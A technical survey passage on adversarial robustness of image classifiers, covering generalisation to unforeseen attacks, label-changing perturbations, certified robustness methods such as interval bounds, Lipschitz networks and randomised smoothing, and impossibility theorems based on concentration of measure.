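A defender can't train a network against every kind of small change, so it matters how well robustness extends to attacks not used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using eight kinds of attack. They then took the networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes and scored them on six other attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, each optimised to cause errors. A score of 100 means a network does as well as networks trained against that attack.

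| ℓ∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some ℓ∞ training helped a great deal against the other attacks, but raising the size of the ℓ∞ changes beyond 8/255 made the networks less robust to those attacks, even though the ℓ∞ score stayed high. Training against ℓ2 changes gave the better score of 50.7, and training against both norms gave 50.9 but took twice the computation. In a revised version of the test, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new.

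Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack: three limited by different norms, one that recolours the image, two that distort it spatially, two that alter its JPEG data, and one limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. They ran each kind at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks per model. They scored a model on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack, then multiplying by 100.

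The best average score was 67.76. The best worst-case score, which counts only a model's poorest result, was 3.30. Every model did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. Spatial distortions were the hardest, and the best model averaged only 38.48 on elastic warping.

The worst-case figures come from a very demanding test, with attacks that extend to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the usual one. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy adjusts for some of this difficulty. But none of the 16 models had trained against all nine kinds of attack, so the results show how badly existing defences cope with unfamiliar changes. They don't show how well a single network could do if it trained on all nine.

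Dai and colleagues also found that two patterns from single-norm tests did not hold reliably here. Networks with 18 or 34 layers generally scored higher than those with 50 or 101. Training with a million generated pictures raised average scores but improved the worst-case score only for networks trained against all three norms together.

How far robustness extends also depends on the network's design. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, then used AutoAttack to test them against ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and ℓ1 changes of up to 75. Their most robust network scored 56.28% in the ℓ∞ norm, 49.40% in ℓ2 and 23.60% in ℓ1. An older design, ResNet-50, scored 35.54%, 18.16% and 3.90%.

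In one small network, Singh and colleagues replaced the first layer, which cuts the picture into separate patches, with two layers of overlapping filters. Under their basic training method, ℓ∞ accuracy barely changed, from 37.1% to 37.6%, but ℓ2 accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.6%. They do not know why. But the norms and budgets stayed the same, so geometry alone cannot explain the original network's poor results.

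Methods that train against several norms at once are still improving slowly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each picture to specialised sub-networks. On 100 ImageNet classes, it classified 39.65% of pictures correctly under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks alike, compared with 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 18.23% and 15.86%. Such results are hard to compare between papers because researchers have not agreed on a set of budgets. *S2O* reports CIFAR-10 results for two sets, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255.

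Another approach is to keep training as new attacks appear. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2025 method that helps networks stay robust to earlier attacks while they learn to resist new ones. The method was tested on more than 100 combinations of attacks, but it does not guarantee robustness to kinds of attack that never appear in training.

### Changes that a classifier should not ignore

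Raising the limit on perturbation size would cover more kinds of change, but it can also let in changes that alter the correct answer. A network that keeps its original answer after such a change is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that robust networks often make this mistake.

For each of 100 MNIST test digits, the researchers searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the test digit to resemble that training digit while staying within the budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

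| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic alterations that changed people's answer | Handmade alterations that changed people's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People were not simply careless, since they agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it matched people's answers 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% was correct, but it was about agreement with the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered digits.

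Ordinary networks make this mistake less often. On the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than ordinary ones on such digits.

Normal test scores do not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and tidied, and few if any resemble the altered ones. A network can therefore score well by relying on a feature that is hard to change but has little to do with the digit's identity. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be unreliable for handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the excessive insensitivity but did not remove it.

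For photographs, most known label-changing perturbations exceed the usual budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain print. Even 8/255 may change the correct label of some CIFAR-10 images, given how many attacked images people mislabelled in the scaling-law study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

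No budget can include every harmless change without also including some that alter what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A budget of 19 would require a classifier to give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label, and a smaller budget would exclude some harmless noise.

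They also proved that a perfect measure of how small a change is would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, pictures with the same label would always be closer together than pictures with different labels. Anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

### Norm limits as a minimal test

Carlini and colleagues in effect defend norm limits as a minimal test that any robust model must pass, and most of these criticisms do not undermine that defence. A CIFAR-10 network with 75% robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm can have at most 75% accuracy against all small changes, and possibly much less.

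This argument holds as long as the perturbation budget is too small to change the correct label. A budget of 0.4 on MNIST is large enough to change it, so a classifier that agreed with people would fail the test. The argument also supports only the conclusion that a classifier which fails the test is not robust. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points but the score on the other attacks fell by almost 5, so a classifier can do better on the minimal test and be less robust overall.

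## How much robustness can be proved?

Attacks can show that a classifier is not robust, but only a proof can rule out every attack within the perturbation budget. Classifiers can be proved robust on far fewer images than they classify correctly under attack. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 35%, while the top network on RobustBench is about 74% accurate under attack.

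A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently mislabels a picture, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every nearby picture. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test picture only if the network labels it correctly and the certificate covers every perturbation within the budget.

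Researchers obtain certificates in three main ways. They calculate bounds on a network's outputs, build networks whose outputs cannot change much when the input changes slightly, or take a network's most common prediction across many noisy copies of each picture.

### Calculating bounds on the outputs

The simplest bounds come from interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. Most image networks alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums, with ReLU functions, which turn negative values into zero. If the inputs to a linear layer have ranges with centres c and half-widths r, its outputs have ranges with

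$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and b a fixed offset. The ReLU then turns any negative end of a range into zero. If the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout the final ranges, no allowed change can alter the answer.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), which compares methods for training provably robust networks, gives the example of a small network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final result.

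These ranges are exact, but intervals don't record how values depend on each other. If a network computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂) twice and subtracted one copy from the other, the result would always be 0, but the computed interval would run from −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

An exact verifier gets tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is linear as long as its input stays on one side of zero. If the input's range includes zero, the verifier treats the two sides as separate cases and computes bounds for each. This eventually gives the right answer, but 100 such ReLUs can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

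In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard because these networks can represent logical formulas. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x means "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 1 if at least one of x, y and z is true, and 0 if none is. A network can check many such conditions and add up the results, with extra units to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether any input reaches the maximum total is then the same as deciding whether the formula can be true, a standard NP-complete problem.

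That describes the worst case, and verifiers do reach an answer for many pictures. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed a leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds per picture. For one training method on CIFAR-10, verification took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged, so the extra time produced few additional proofs.

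Bounds work much better on networks trained to make them tight. Adversarial training minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss that may be too low. Certified training minimises an upper bound on that loss, usually computed with intervals. Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results, which Mao and colleagues attribute to a less smooth loss that is harder to minimise. The best recent methods combine intervals with attacks. One such method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an adversarial example. Another, SABR, applies intervals only to a small box around an adversarial example.

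### Networks whose outputs cannot change quickly

A network's scores F have Lipschitz constant L if they never change by more than L times the change in the input. In the ℓ2 norm, this means

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. If L is known, the answer cannot change within the radius

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

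If the list of scores moves a distance s, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most √2 × s. The factor is √2 because one score can fall while the other rises.

With a margin of 0.2 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141, or 36/255, a standard test radius for these networks. The guarantee is small in the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by t gives a Euclidean length of about 55.4 × t, so the certificate covers such changes only up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one step in the colour values of an ordinary image file.

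Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on L. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any input. Ten layers that can each double a length give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certificate almost useless even if the network stretches no real picture that much. A large margin alone is also weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture on which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07. On the same picture, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

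Designers usually build such networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced this computation by moving the weights directly along the set of orthogonal matrices and correcting the small accumulated errors after each pass through the data.

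Hu and colleagues also proved that a filter sliding over a single image channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the channel and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of learned filters to combine information from neighbouring positions. These savings allowed the researchers to train ImageNet networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The earlier Lipschitz networks in their ImageNet comparison had fewer than 100 million.

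A trained Lipschitz network produces a certificate with a single evaluation, but the guarantee depends on the software computing the Lipschitz constant L correctly. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in Leino and colleagues' original code for globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. One common way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

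### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the picture, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, it cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

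Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the original classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. A vote share of 90% then means that the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, which is a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. Moving the picture that far towards the boundary ties the vote. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the original classifier, so smoothing is also a Lipschitz method.

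Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound from a sample. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million lowers that limit only to about 3.0σ, though Hu and colleagues argue that any chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. Computation is a bigger drawback than this risk, since Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture for standard smoothing on one graphics card.

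Raising the noise level σ can increase certified accuracy at large radii but lower it at small ones. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1, while one with σ = 1 had 32.2% at radius 0.5 and 19.3% at radius 1. They proposed using another smoothed network to choose σ separately for each picture. The certified radius is then the smaller of two radii, one within which the choice of σ is stable and one within which the label is stable. This method had a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method of this kind and 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25.

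Improving the classifier's accuracy on noisy pictures helps more. A common approach first removes the noise with a diffusion model, then passes the cleaned picture to a classifier. The diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and alters the picture. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made these errors especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 59% with ordinary random noise to 64%.

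### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

The ℓ∞ changes of up to ε form a cube around an image, and an ℓ2 certificate covers all of them only if its radius reaches the cube's corners. For an image with d values, the corners are ε√d from the centre, which is about 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.8% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while interval methods certify about 35% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

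The problem grows with the size of the picture. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With a 90% vote, the noise would need a σ of about 4.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would hide almost everything in the picture.

Three papers from 2020 showed that a different kind of noise would not solve this. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that to certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible original classifier, the noise must have a typical size of at least order ε√d in nearly every pixel. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved that if the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for each value, the largest ℓ∞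 radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Yang, Duan and colleagues found the same limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* for certificates that use only the shares of the vote.

The √d appears when the original classifier depends only on the average pixel value. Averaging d independent noisy values makes the noise √d times smaller, so a shift of ε in every pixel is easy to detect unless the noise in each pixel is about ε√d. Smoothing treats the original classifier as a black box, so its certificate must hold even in this case.

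These theorems limit one method of proof, not the robustness of classifiers. They do not apply to interval bounds, for example, because those use the network's weights.

### The best certified accuracies

Mao and colleagues used different methods to train the same seven-layer network to resist perturbations bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. For each test, the table shows the best certified accuracy, that network's accuracy under attack, and the best accuracy under attack achieved with adversarial training.

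| Test | ℓ∞ radius | Certified training: clean | Certified training: proved | Certified training: under attack | Adversarial training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.58% | 98.97% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 42.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% | 33.16% |

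In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched more widely for good training settings and raised both clean and certified accuracy. The gains were about two percentage points on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and more than one point for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, they found that progress had stalled and simple interval training from 2018 was still among the best methods when clean accuracy mattered more than certified accuracy.

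All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose settings for CIFAR-10, every method scored lower.

In the ℓ2 norm, the leading results come from Lipschitz networks at small radii and from smoothing at larger ones:

| Test | ℓ2 radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
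|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
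| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 64% on ImageNet has a standard error of about five points. They list an older smoothing method, SmoothAdv, as slightly better than their own method on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, with 63.4%.

### Weak proofs or weak models?

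Certified accuracy can be low because the network is vulnerable or because the proof method misses some of its robustness. For networks with certified training, vulnerability explains nearly all of the shortfall at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network has 36.02% accuracy under attack and 35.41% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points.

The best adversarially trained network in the same comparison kept 42.48% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Many of the network's predictions may well be robust, but current verifiers cannot prove it.

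The full gap on CIFAR-10 is about 38 points, between a certified accuracy of 35.4% and the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench. With the same small network, adversarial training scores only about 7 points higher under attack than the best certified accuracy. Most of the gap therefore appears only with the much larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images used to set the record. Exact verification rapidly gets harder as networks grow, so nobody knows how much of the record's robustness a better verifier could prove.

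Certified training also seems to make networks weaker. Intervals stay tight when few ReLUs can switch between zero and positive values, and interval training reduces that number partly by turning many ReLUs off. Mao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks kept more units active at the larger budget, while networks with certified training did not. This fits the clean accuracies at 8/255, which were 79% for the best adversarially trained network and 54% for the best certified one.

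Some images may be inherently hard to classify robustly. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, six certified training methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test digits. If the methods had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been close to zero. But all six rely on intervals, so they may share a weakness.

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to another norm can greatly understate a network's robustness. Lai, Huang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Its certified accuracy was 42.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. An ℓ2 ball must be slightly larger than that to contain every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, so the certificates prove at most about 42.5% accuracy against such changes. When attacked with changes of that size, the network was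 still 68.8% accurate. At 8/255, its accuracy under attack was only 21.0%, so the network itself was weak against changes that large.

Even within the ℓ2 norm, certified accuracy depends heavily on the model. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing reaches 64% certified accuracy and LipNeXt 22.4%. LipNeXt's clean accuracy in that test is only 41.0%, so even perfect proofs would leave it far below smoothing. Larger Lipschitz networks do better. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

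In principle, a Lipschitz certificate can prove all the robustness a classifier has. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores each image by its distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its certified radius is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain Lipschitz networks can approximate any such score as closely as desired over a bounded region. So if a robust classifier with two labels exists, some network can certify nearly all of its robustness, though that network might be enormous and training might never find it.

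## Do impossibility theorems rule out a robust image classifier?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proved several theorems showing that, under certain assumptions about the inputs, any classifier has adversarial examples close to most of its inputs. All of them rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size. The theorems do not rule out a robust classifier for photographs. Some assume data far more spread out than photographs are. In another, "most inputs" means most possible arrays of pixel values, nearly all of which look like static.

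### Concentration of measure in pictures of static

A picture the size of those in CIFAR-10 looks like coloured static if each of its 3,072 values is chosen at random between 0 and 1. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, analyse a classifier that adds up all the values and gives one label if the total is below half its maximum and another label otherwise. For these static pictures, half the maximum is 1,536 and the total has a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16, so about 95% of them have a total between 1,504 and 1,568. An attacker can therefore change the label of about 95% of them by moving every value by 32/3,072, or about 2.7/255.

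This change has a Euclidean length of about 0.58, while two random static pictures are typically 22.6 apart. Adding pixels increases the distance between the pictures but not the length of the change.

The totals vary so little because the values are independent, and high ones cancel low ones. In a photograph, neighbouring values tend to be high or low together. A fairly dark photograph with an average value of 0.3 has a total of about 922, and its ℓ2 distance from this classifier's boundary is about 11.

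Adding up the values may look like an unusually fragile way to classify, but in the ℓ2 norm no other way of dividing static into two equal classes does much better. The general principle is easiest to see on the surface of a sphere. Take any region that covers at least half the surface and add every point within a distance ε of it. By a classical result called an isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged region is at least as big as it would be if the original region were a half-sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a formula for that case. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the enlarged half-sphere covers at least

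$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the surface. On an ordinary globe, with n = 3, adding a band of width 0.1 raises the coverage from 50% to 55%. With n = 3,072, the same band leaves out only about one part in 7 million. The inequality holds for regions of any shape, so it applies to any classifier.

### Theorems that start from a classifier's errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in 500 dimensions. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 around it. They proved that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

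$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. With an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The errors do least harm when they form a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions a cap that holds 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, and nearly all the other points lie near the equator too.

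One network that Gilmer and colleagues trained made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack confined to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. They also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the largest that the theorem allows at that rate, so these networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

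The theorem does not limit a classifier with no errors, and one is easy to write down for this task. It checks whether a point is more or less than 1.15 from the centre. It is always right, and it stays right after any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust method, which links points that are close together. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. With a cut-off slightly above 1.41, the method links only inner points, and a small change to a point does not alter its links.

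*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated space. It uses the concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie more than a distance b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of a misclassified input.

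The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs were further than b₁ from every error. By concentration, all but a share α(b₁) of the space would then lie within b₁ of one of these inputs. The errors take up more than α(b₁), so at least one error would also lie within b₁ of one of them, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs must therefore be within b₁ of an error. Applying concentration again to these inputs shows that all but α(b₂) of the space lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

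For static pictures of any size, α(b) is at most e^(−πb²) in the ℓ2 norm. So if a classifier mislabels just over 1% of them, more than half of all static pictures are within an ℓ2 distance of 1.21 from a mislabeled one, and at least 99% are within 2.42.

This theorem uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier either. It also requires concentrated inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many mathematical spaces that are concentrated, but leave open whether photographs are.

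### Theorems that assume spread-out data

Two other theorems do not require the classifier to make errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that pictures come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d normally distributed random numbers into a picture. The generator must be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving the list by a distance t moves the picture by at most L × t. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share whose label can change within a distance η is at least

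$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof applies concentration to the lists of random numbers. Most lists are close to one whose picture gets a different label, and because the generator is smooth, the two pictures are also close.

Whether 2L is small depends on d. Suppose L = 1 and the pictures have the same typical length as the lists, about √d. Then a change of size 2L is 20% of a picture's length when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000.

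Fawzi and colleagues also show that if the generator only approximates the real pictures, their limit on the average distance to an adversarial example rises by no more than the approximation error. They offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between classifiers, too. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of pictures, and no label covers more than 49%, then for at least 81% of pictures a single change within 2L alters both answers.

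They tested the limit on CIFAR-10 with a generator that makes each picture from 100 random numbers. They estimated that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the pictures must have an adversarial example within a distance of 10% of a typical picture's norm. The measured distance for an adversarially trained network was 0.2%, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier about 50 times as robust.

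Shafahi and colleagues do without a generator. They assume only that no class is too densely packed anywhere in the cube of possible pictures. Let U be the highest density of a class, on a scale where uniform static has a density of 1. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, then the share of the class that it either mislabels or can be made to mislabel by an ℓ2 change of up to ε is at least

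$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found a misprint in the exponent. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the fraction is 0.0432/6.28 ≈ 0.0069, so the bound is 99.3%. For other densities at ε = 1, the bound is 1 − 0.0069 × U. When U exceeds about 145, the bound is negative and gives no information.

In thousands of dimensions, a density of 145 is very low. A class of pictures of static in which no value is ever in the top 1% of its range fills 0.99^3,072 of the cube, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its density is about 2.6 × 10¹³. At that density, the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 3. Nothing suggests that this slightly darker static is easier to classify robustly, so the bound fails here because it is weak.

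Photographs are much further from uniform static. Shafahi and colleagues point out that U equals 1 only if the pixels are uniform and uncorrelated, while neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly correlated. They also show that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make robustness harder. If every pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced by a b-by-b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier and the ℓ2 norm of the picture both grow by a factor of b.

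MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as CIFAR-10 pictures. Yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the norm used to measure perturbations.

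Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to attackers who want a particular wrong label. If every label covers at least a tenth of the cube, reaching a chosen label takes only about √(ln 10/π) ≈ 0.86 more ℓ2 distance, in any number of dimensions. The extension still depends on U, so it is no more informative about densely packed classes than the original.

The theorems of Fawzi and Shafahi apply to every way of labelling pictures, including the correct one. If photographs met the assumptions closely enough to give a strong bound at some small distance, most photographs would be within that distance of a picture with a different correct label. A classifier that changed its answer within that distance might well be right. But if small changes don't affect the correct labels, photographs cannot meet the assumptions that closely. Fawzi and colleagues likewise conclude that if human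 vision withstands small changes, no smooth generator with a very large d can produce natural photographs.

### A theorem about every possible picture

Dai and Gifford make no assumption about the data. They count every array of pixel values that a picture file can hold, which for CIFAR-10's format is 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one array and no more than half of them.

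Their theorem covers pictures of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value. For any c > 0, fewer than 2e^(−c²/2) of the arrays in an interesting class keep their label under every ℓ2 change of size up to

$$c + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}.$$

For a 32 by 32 colour picture with 8 bits per value, c = 2 gives a distance of 2 + 0.43 = 2.43 and a share of 2e^(−2) ≈ 27%. At least 73% of the arrays in any interesting class therefore have an array with a different label within an ℓ2 distance of 2.43.

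That distance is larger than the 1.74 that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, so we can't infer from the 73% how many arrays change label within that budget. The formula is uninformative for distances below about 1.61, where it gives a share above 100%, and the usual ℓ2 budget is only 0.5.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem gives no information at any useful budget. For a general p-norm with p of at least 2, the distance is the expression above raised to the power 2/p. As p approaches infinity, this power approaches zero and the distance approaches 1, the full range of a pixel. An attacker with that budget can turn any image into any other. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is also uninformative, since it comes to about −4 at ε = 8/255 and U = 1.

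A simple classifier shows that a better proof could not fix this. It labels an array "cat" if the first value is at most 127 and "truck" otherwise, so each label covers exactly half of all arrays. A change of up to 8 steps can alter the label only if the first value is between 120 and 135, which is true of 16 of the 256 possible values. About 94% of the arrays in each class are therefore robust at 8/255. This classifier is useless for photographs, but it means no theorem can show that most arrays in every interesting class are vulnerable at that budget. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.51 can change the label of any array by altering its first value.

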